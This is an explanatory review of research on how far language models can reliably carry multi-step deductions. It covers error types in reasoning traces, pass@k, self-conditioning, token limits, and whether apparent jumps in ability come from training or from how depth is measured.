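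ScaleLogic's own problems don't suit tests that allow many attempts, because a model can pick the right one of four conclusions by luck. The eight other benchmarks give some indication. After the deepest training with the richest rules, the average share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 67 to 76 percent. On the 2024 AIME, the number solved this way rose from 12 of 30 to 20. Part of that gain may be chance, because models trained on plain chains solved between 12 and 16 even though their average accuracy barely improved.

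On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the share of questions solved at least once fell from 76 to 72 percent, while average accuracy rose from 43 to 48 percent. This resembles the pattern Yue and colleagues describe.

Eight attempts are too few to settle the dispute. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. The original model could therefore have solved many of the problems that Wang and colleagues' model newly solved, if given more attempts.

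### Why reliable depth can rise under either view

Reliable depth depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, so training can increase it without adding a new kind of reasoning. GPT-4o could solve most medium zebra puzzles in 128 attempts but not in one, which shows how large that increase can potentially be.

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 95 to 99.5 percent, with independent errors and no way to guess the answer. The depth at which it succeeds half the time rises from about 13 steps to 138. The table compares the model's chances of success before and after training at three depths.

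| Depth | Before training, one attempt | Before training, at least once in 1,000 attempts | After training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7% | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 138 | 0.08% | 57% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 0.02% | 22% |

On a 50-step problem, the original model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, so training would seem to have added no ability. On a 300-step problem, the original model would almost never succeed in the same number of attempts, so training would seem to have created an ability. In both cases, training only lowered the error rate on steps the model could already make. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the length of the test problems.

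This also explains how a curriculum can teach a model to solve problems that it initially had almost no realistic chance of solving. An untrained model would almost never earn a reward on a 300-step problem, but it sometimes solves 50-step problems, and training on those raises its chances at 100 or 150 steps. Each stage makes the next one learnable, even if it rewards only what the model could already do occasionally.

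## How have the errors at the limit of reliable depth changed?

An accuracy score counts all failures the same, whether the model misread a rule, followed a useless one or ran out of tokens. To tell them apart, researchers look for the first step that went wrong in the model's written reasoning. Later errors are less informative because they often follow from the first.

### GPT-3: valid steps in the wrong direction

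On five-step PrOntoQA problems about invented categories, 93.2 percent of the steps InstructGPT wrote followed from the premises by the rule the correct proofs use. Saparov and He classed 5.9 percent as invalid. Yet the model often failed to complete the proof.

In one problem, InstructGPT had to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The correct proof goes from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, then uses the rule that dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT followed this proof as far as dumpus, but then applied a different rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and went on to numpus, where the chain of rules ends. There it made up a rule, "Numpuses are jompuses", which led back to zumpus. It concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "true".

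The step to vumpus is valid but doesn't help answer the question. Saparov and He call such steps misleading. They found that the first unusual step in a failed proof was misleading far more often than invalid. InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but the longer it stayed away, the less likely it was to return. Making many attempts did not solve this, because on the problems it got wrong, the model gave the incorrect proof a higher probability than the correct one.

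Smaller models in the GPT-3 family more often made invalid steps or skipped steps. As the models grew, these errors became rarer and misleading steps replaced them. All the models worked on the same kinds of problem, so this is good evidence that the errors really changed.

Misleading steps make a model's measured depth depend on how many choices a problem contains. A model that applies every rule correctly but makes the right choice nine times in ten would solve 90 percent of problems with one choice and 59 percent of those with five, even if all the proofs were the same length.

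### GPT-4: one mistake that spreads

*Faith and Fate* (2023) tests GPT-4 and earlier models on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. The researchers draw each calculation as a graph that links each value to the earlier values used to compute it, then compare the values the model writes with the correct ones. They distinguish three kinds of error. Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 24, which should give 148 + 740 = 888.

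- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, such as 37 × 4 = 138.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong input, such as 138 + 740 = 878.
- A restoration error is a wrong calculation that produces the correct value, such as 138 + 740 = 888.

Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Based on their results, the researchers suggest that models can perform single steps, perhaps from memory, but can't plan and combine them.

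The number of propagation errors is weak evidence for that conclusion, because rare, random slips would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of making a local error at each step of a 20-step chain. There is a 32 percent chance that a value is already wrong before the last step, but only about a 1.4 percent chance that the first mistake occurs at the last step.

Propagation errors can also distort estimates of depth. In this example, about 19 percent of all values would be wrong. A researcher who counted each wrong value as a separate failure would estimate a step accuracy of 81 percent and a 50 percent depth of about 3 steps. The true figures are 98 percent and 34 steps.

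### Right answers from wrong steps

In the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5 percent of correct answers followed a wrong step. The rate varied widely between tasks and models, as the table shows.

| Model | Grid | Pointers | Social relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 8% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 29% | 62% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 6% | 12% | 13% |

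The percentages for social relations are rough, because Claude gave only about 25 correct answers on that task, Gemini 13 and DeepSeek 8.

Chapra and colleagues describe these answers as lucky guesses. That is plausible for the social task, where the question concerns a single pair of agents. The researchers checked 20 such answers and found none that the model had reached by a different but valid route. Luck is a poor explanation for the grid task, where nine numbers can be arranged in 362,880 ways. On that task, Claude probably corrected its mistake later or worked out the answer without relying on what it had written.

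When a model reaches right answers through wrong steps, its depth looks greater than it is, especially where sound solutions are rare. The position of the first error provides a check. In Claude's failed attempts at the social task, the first error came at step 4.3 on average. If step accuracy is constant, this implies a step accuracy of about 0.77 and a 50 percent depth of 2.6 steps. The published fit, which uses only final answers, gives 0.863 and 4.7 steps.

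Requiring every written step to be correct would create the opposite problem for reasoning models, which can write a wrong step and then fix it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's earlier mistakes can also make its next step less accurate. Sinha and colleagues saw this when models kept a running total over many turns of conversation. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

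The later errors could have come from the length of the conversation or from the earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they had written. If the correct totals were 88, 57 and −7, for example, the altered history might show 88, 52 and −7. They varied the share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted mistakes.

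Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in earlier turns rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger size did not prevent it. Even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, became less accurate. They suggest that this is a side effect of training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong totals is likely to contain another.

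Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. There are two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text.
- The software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently.

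The models did not refer back to their earlier totals in their thinking, so they presumably added up the whole list again to find each new one. The second explanation also gets some support from Gemma3-12B, a model without thinking, which stayed accurate for longer when the researchers removed older turns from the conversation.

Prompting was less effective. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still became less accurate after a history with mistakes. Asking them to check their previous total helped at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same request and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

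The experiment planted mistakes only in earlier replies. Its results don't rule out that a mistake in a reasoning model's current chain of thought could make further mistakes more likely, since the model still reads that chain as it writes.

Self-conditioning, in which one error leads to others, has less effect on reliable depth than it might seem to. If one mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong, further mistakes can't lower the score. Chapra and colleagues argue that self-conditioning must make accuracy fall faster than geometric decay predicts. This does not follow, because step accuracy in their model is measured only on steps with no earlier mistake.

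Measuring step accuracy on all steps, including those after a mistake, can understate reliable depth. Suppose a model is right on 99 percent of steps until its first error and on 90 percent afterwards. Its average step accuracy over many 100-step runs would be 95.7 percent, which implies a 50 percent depth of about 16 steps, but its actual 50 percent depth is 69 steps. Self-conditioning does, however, lower reliable depth on tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

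### DeepSeek-R1: overlooked and invented links

The reasoning models of 2025 could explore one branch and then try another, so a wrong turn was less likely to lead to a wrong answer. To find out what caused errors instead, Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's thinking in 40 cases on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300. A path existed in every case, but R1 answered that there was none in 20 of them and gave a wrong path in the other 20.

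| Error | "No path" (20 cases) | Wrong path (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a necessary edge along the way | 15 | 13 |
| Missed a branch at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

The columns add up to more than 20 because some cases contained several errors. In one case, R1 wrote that the edge from node 860 to node 227 "is not listed", although it was. In another, it found one edge leaving the start node and wrongly called it the only one, which removed the correct branch from the search.

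After an oversight like this, R1 usually searched the remaining branch correctly. If that branch didn't reach the goal, "no path" was a reasonable conclusion from an incomplete list of edges. Rameshkumar and colleagues compare this pattern to the propagation errors in *Faith and Fate*. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 both overlooked an edge and invented one, which let it reach the goal along the wrong branch.

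These counts show which errors R1 makes, but not how common each one is overall, because the researchers chose the cases by the type of answer. R1's accuracy already falls at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and these graphs are far beyond that limit, so errors near the limit might be different.

Overlooked edges make measured depth depend on the length of the list as well as the length of the path. Invented edges can make a model look better than it is. If the test had measured only whether a model could tell that a path existed, all 20 wrong paths would have counted as correct answers.

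### The models of 2026: answering "unprovable"

On the Prolog programs built by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more often as depth increased beyond 10, although half of the questions are provable. By depths 16 to 18, they gave this answer to the great majority of questions. GPT-5.5 showed a milder version of this bias.

At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable questions. In each case, it wrote in its reasoning that some condition had no support, although the program contained what was needed. For example, a model might need the fact `s(o1)`, wrongly write that the program doesn't include it, and answer "unprovable". GPT-5.5 made similar errors, typically beginning the proof correctly and then writing that a necessary fact or rule was missing.

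Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret the bias as models effectively giving up when a proof becomes too long. But a constant, low rate of oversights could also produce it, because overlooking one fact makes a provable statement look unprovable. Suppose a model overlooks the support for one statement in a thousand. A complete proof has about 230 statements at depth 10 and 4,250 at depth 20, so the model would wrongly reject about 20 percent of provable questions at depth 10 and nearly 99 percent at depth 20.

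Oversights would also lead to correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable questions at depth 22, but identified the altered fact that breaks the proof for only 34. For another 21, it attributed the failure to facts that could be proved. It gave a vague or incomplete argument for 15 and no reasoning for 14. The 21 cases look like oversights, while the last two groups fit with giving up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, identifying the altered fact in only 11 percent of its 91 correct rejections.

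The figures for GPT-5.5 are less certain because OpenAI provides only a summary of its thinking, which could leave out the real reason. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 itself to extract and check the reasons, and verified 10 percent of the problems by hand. DeepSeek's full reasoning is visible, so hidden thinking can't explain its result.

If a model is biased towards one answer, the mix of questions can determine its measured depth. In a test with only unprovable questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score 91 percent at depth 22 and seem not to have reached its limit. With only provable questions, it would score at most 3 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would reveal the bias.

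Unprovable questions also take less work than provable ones of the same depth. At depth 22, an ordinary Prolog interpreter needs a median of about 16,800 lines of working to confirm a provable statement, but only about 6,200 to reject an unprovable one, because it can stop when it finds the missing fact. The depth label therefore overstates the work needed for an unprovable question.

### Answers cut off by the token limit

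The Qwen3.5 models mainly failed differently, by running out of tokens before they answered. They were the only models in the study whose outputs kept getting longer as depth increased.

Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a small study presented at an ICLR workshop, separates such cases from errors of reasoning. Three open reasoning models with 14 to 32 billion parameters each attempted 15 competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Rathva sorted the failures into three types:

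- The token limit cut off a sound approach before it reached an answer. This accounted for 8 of the 11 errors classified.
- Several models made the same invalid deduction. This accounted for 2 of the 11. On one problem, all three models answered 196 when the correct answer was 756.
- A model disproved its own answer and submitted it anyway. This happened once, in a separate test with 8,192 tokens. QwQ-32B showed that 34 was wrong, then gave 34 as its answer with 505 tokens left. The correct answer was 797.

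The sample is too small to show how common each type is, and the published counts don't fully agree. Rathva reports that only 1 of the 12 runs that ended naturally was wrong, but the shared answer of 196 should account for three wrong runs that ended naturally.

The study shows how much a token limit can affect a score. The models solved 11 of the 12 problems they finished within the limit, but only 11 of 45 overall. If researchers count unfinished runs as wrong, measured depth can reflect the token limit more than the model's reasoning. Excluding these runs biases measured depth upward, because models are more likely to finish easier problems.

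### Has the main error really changed?

Taken in order, these studies suggest that models' errors have shifted from choosing the wrong step to losing track of premises, but the tests also changed. The PrOntoQA problem about Alex has 18 premises, and most steps require the model to choose between naming a property and moving to the next category. The Prolog programs contain no wrong branches for a model working backward, but a typical program of depth 20 has more than 6,000 facts and rules, so the model has many chances to overlook one.

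The graphs used to test R1 are better evidence because they contain both branches and long lists. R1's errors on them came mainly from overlooking or inventing edges rather than from being unable to leave a wrong branch. The researchers report these error counts only for R1, so they can't be compared directly with an older model's.

Bad choices haven't disappeared either. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns solving Tower of Hanoi, they often made legal moves that led back to earlier positions. Like InstructGPT's step to vumpus, these moves were valid but made no progress toward the goal.

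A model's written reasoning may also not show the real cause of its error. A model that stops searching early can still write that a fact is missing, because that is the natural justification for answering "unprovable". It would then look as if the model had overlooked a premise. OpenAI hides the thinking of its reasoning models, so much of the evidence about overlooked premises comes from DeepSeek's models.

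A direct test would give models from each generation the same problems, varying the number of branches and the number of premises separately. If the main error has changed, extra branches should lower accuracy most in the older models, and extra premises should lower it most in the newer ones.

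## Do apparent jumps come from training or from the way depth is measured?

A model's score on long problems can jump between two releases even if its accuracy on single steps improved no faster than before. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about "emergent abilities", which earlier researchers had defined as abilities that small models lack and large ones have.

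Suppose an answer has five tokens and only a perfect answer gets credit. If accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of perfect answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The chance of a perfect answer decays geometrically with the number of tokens, just as the chance of a correct deduction does with the number of steps.

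Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to rise suddenly as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and found that the models improved smoothly with size.

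Small tests also made jumps look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 problems, and a zero makes it seem to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

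"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" doesn't claim that sudden abilities are impossible. Its explanation of apparent jumps covers only one task and one model family at a time, so it can't show by itself whether a new kind of training, such as o1's, caused a real jump.

### The replies

Some sudden changes still appear when performance is scored on a gradual scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and two of school maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. On the exam questions, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer had the same turning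 point, although that score isn't all-or-nothing. Another gradual measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. Their results are good evidence that improvement starts at a particular loss, but not that accuracy then leaps to a high level.

Luck in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose fairly smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues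 replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

Large models are too expensive to train many times, so it is hard to check whether a jump between two releases is partly due to random variation between training runs. Such variation is a poor explanation when models from several laboratories all show the same jump.

There is also evidence that models can learn suddenly within a single training run. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews experiments in which models first memorise answers and later, quite abruptly, learn to combine several steps without writing them out. If one release stopped short of that point and the next passed it, the jump between them would reflect a real difference in ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

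Scores that give partial credit have their own problems. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to getting the word right. Partial credit is also misleading in deduction, because a proof with 19 correct steps out of 20 still doesn't establish its conclusion. A sudden rise in reliable depth can therefore matter a great deal to users even if step errors fell steadily.

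### What steady progress looks like

If a laboratory halves its models' step error rate with each release, reliable depth roughly doubles each time. The table shows six such releases, assuming that accuracy decays geometrically with depth and that models don't guess.

| Release | Errors per 100 steps | 50 percent depth | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 66% | 0% |
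| 2 | 4 | 17 | 82% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 2 | 34 | 90% | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 69 | 95% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 138 | 98% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 277 | 99% | 61% |

A researcher who tested five-step problems would report that progress was slowing, while one who tested 200-step problems would report a breakthrough around the fourth or fifth release. On an ordinary graph, the depths seem to rise sharply at the end, but on a logarithmic scale they form a straight line.

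Something similar may be happening with software tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, which found that the length of tasks agents complete half the time has doubled about every seven months.

A real jump should appear as a break in the line when depth is plotted on a logarithmic scale. All-or-nothing scoring alone can't create such a break. If each added step lowers the chance of a fully correct answer by the same factor, and the error rate per step falls in a straight line on that scale, then depth also rises in a straight line.

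### Comparisons on the same task

The next table collects the closest comparisons on a single task. The NLGraph score for the older model includes a correction for guessing.

| Test | Models | Change | Training changed? | Prompt changed? | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, with a worked example | GPT-4 (Dec 2023), o3 (June 2025) | 94% to 100% | yes | no | 92 to 912 |
| NLGraph, hard graphs | text-davinci-003 (2023), o3-mini (2025) | 66% to 99% | yes | yes, and the task | larger for o3-mini |
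| ZebraLogic, medium puzzles | GPT-4o, o1-preview (both 2024) | 20% to 88% | yes | no | about 540 to 5,700 |
| Running sum, 80 percent threshold | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 (tested in 2025) | at most 6 words to over 100 | yes | yes, V3 had to answer directly | almost none to at most 32,000 |
| Swaps, 50 percent threshold | GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and on (tested in 2026) | 4 to at least 700 | no | only the setting | one number to at most 8,192 |
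| ProofGrid, forgiving checker | GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 15% to 98% | yes | no | larger for GPT-5.2 |

The running sum shows the sharpest jump between two models, from 6 words for DeepSeek's V3 to 100 for R1. That is about four doublings, which would take more than two years at METR's rate, yet DeepSeek released the two models within a month of each other. However, V3 had to answer without writing any steps. Sinha and colleagues report that models of this kind get much further when they write out their reasoning, which models had been able to do since 2022. Some of the gap therefore comes from written reasoning in general and not from R1's training.

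The swap test has the same limitation. It compares two ways of using one model, so it measures how much thinking helps but not when the improvement occurred.

### Successive releases from one laboratory

PrOntoQA and ProofGrid both have results for a series of OpenAI models. In the PrOntoQA tests by McGinness and Baumgartner, the pattern of improvement depends on the prompt. With the plain question, the scores from GPT-3.5 to o3 look like steady progress that is levelling off. With a worked example, scores improved a lot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, did not improve from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and improved slightly from GPT-4o to o3.

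That last gain may be larger than it looks. o3 answered all 289 problems correctly, so its true accuracy is probably at least 99 percent. If we correct for guessing and treat the average problem as two steps, GPT-4's 94 percent accuracy implies a 50 percent depth of about 11, while 99 percent implies about 69. Depths extrapolated from a three-step test are unreliable, but the calculation shows that a small gain in accuracy near 100 percent can correspond to a sixfold gain in depth.

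ProofGrid leaves more room for scores to rise. Its shortest known proofs have a median length of 19 lines, so a model's score gives a rough error rate per line.

| Model | Proofs accepted | Implied errors per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 5.4 |
| o3-mini | 41% | 4.6 |
| o3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 0.1 |

The implied error rate fell by a factor of about four both from o3-mini to o3 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, although the scores make the first change look like a leap and the second like a plateau. Error rates also don't show a single break when reasoning models arrived. o3 made far fewer errors than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week, but o3-mini barely beat GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.2 improved on o3 by a larger factor than o3 did on GPT-4.1.

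These error rates are calculated as if every proof were 19 lines long and every line were equally likely to contain an error, so the ratios are more meaningful than the rates themselves. The final ratio is also imprecise because GPT-5.2 failed only about eight of the 400 problems.

### Telling a jump from a steep trend

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the step from GPT-4 to reasoning models as a departure from earlier scaling trends. To support a claim like that, a comparison should meet three conditions:

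- It needs several models on each side of the change, preferably from different laboratories. Two models can't reveal the trend that came before, and either could be unusually lucky or unlucky.
- The models need equal token budgets, or the gain may come from longer answers.
- Scores on both sides need to be well above chance and well below perfect.

NLGraph fails all three conditions because it has only one older model, its task changed, and the newest models have near-perfect scores. PrOntoQA has three models from each date and fixed prompts, but GPT-4 was already close to the ceiling in 2023. The running sum and the swap test have enough models and no limit on problem length, but the models that answer directly have almost no tokens for working out the answer. ProofGrid has enough models and a wide range of scores, but its reasoning models could write more than its other models.

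The results on medium ZebraLogic puzzles come closest to showing a jump that comes from training. More than a dozen non-reasoning models from several companies scored at most 29 percent, while four reasoning models from two companies scored at least 77 percent. No model scored in between. The best non-reasoning model came out after o1-preview, so a steep trend over time can't explain the gap.

The models had unequal token budgets, but Lin and colleagues partly tested whether that mattered. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, GPT-4o wrote about 17,000 tokens per puzzle, roughly three times as many as o1-preview, but solved only 34 percent of the puzzles. The total number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the gap between the models, although the length of a single chain of thought could.

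ZebraLogic also allows a direct check on whether scoring affects the apparent jump. Lin and colleagues report the share of individual cells that each model filled in correctly across puzzles of all sizes. By this measure, the three Llama 3.1 models scored 14, 28 and 46 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54, o1-mini 70, o1-preview 75 and o1 79, which looks like a steady increase. The gap between Sonnet and o1-preview is 21 points for cells, compared with 35 for whole puzzles.

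Scoring therefore accounts for some of the apparent jump, but cell scores measure step accuracy poorly. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the cells right, and many cells take little or no deduction. The smallest Llama model scored below chance, probably because unreadable or incomplete answers counted as wrong.

It is more informative to put the whole-puzzle scores on a logarithmic scale. Under geometric decay, the ratio between two models' step error rates is roughly the ratio of the logarithms of their scores, whatever the number of steps. For Sonnet and o1-preview on medium puzzles,

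$$\frac{\ln 0.289}{\ln 0.882} \approx 10$$

so o1-preview's implied error rate is about a tenth of Sonnet's. The same calculation gives a factor of less than two between Llama 3.1 70B and Sonnet, and about three between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. This gap survives the correction for all-or-nothing scoring, which makes it the best evidence of a real jump among these comparisons.

### Familiar puzzles and moving targets

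Later models may have trained on puzzles that researchers published to test earlier ones. This would make the trend look steeper than it is, and could create a jump at the first release whose training data included a given kind of puzzle.

PrOntoQA and the running sum both generate new problems, so models can't recall specific answers. McGinness and Baumgartner found signs of contamination only in Falcon3 10B, a small model outside the main comparison. But a model can still train on problems in the same format, and on ScaleLogic such training let a small model match one about a hundred times larger.

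Renaming the parts of a familiar puzzle partly tests whether familiar wording explains newer models' lead. This change made Blocksworld far harder for models released before o1. If newer models' scores drop much less, familiar wording is unlikely to be the explanation.

The choice of depths also distorts the trend, because researchers want tests that current models can't yet solve. RuleTaker stopped at depth 5 in 2020, while the Prolog programs of 2026 go to depth 22. Rameshkumar and colleagues built their much deeper graphs because NLGraph had become too easy.

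When a test is designed this way, the newest models start near zero, which hides how far below the threshold they are. In the example of six releases, a laboratory that built a 200-step test when release 3 was new would see scores of 2, 13, 37 and 61 percent from then on, and might wrongly announce a breakthrough. Older models would all score near zero, so the test couldn't show that they had been improving at the same rate.

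Published results are also a selection. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. Multiplying these gives nearly 90,000 possible curves, though their own figure is about a million. Some of these curves would show a sudden rise by chance, and a sudden rise is more likely to attract attention than a smooth one.

Running old models on new tests would remove much of this distortion, but it isn't always possible. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can test it on the deeper graphs. Anyone with enough hardware can still run open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.
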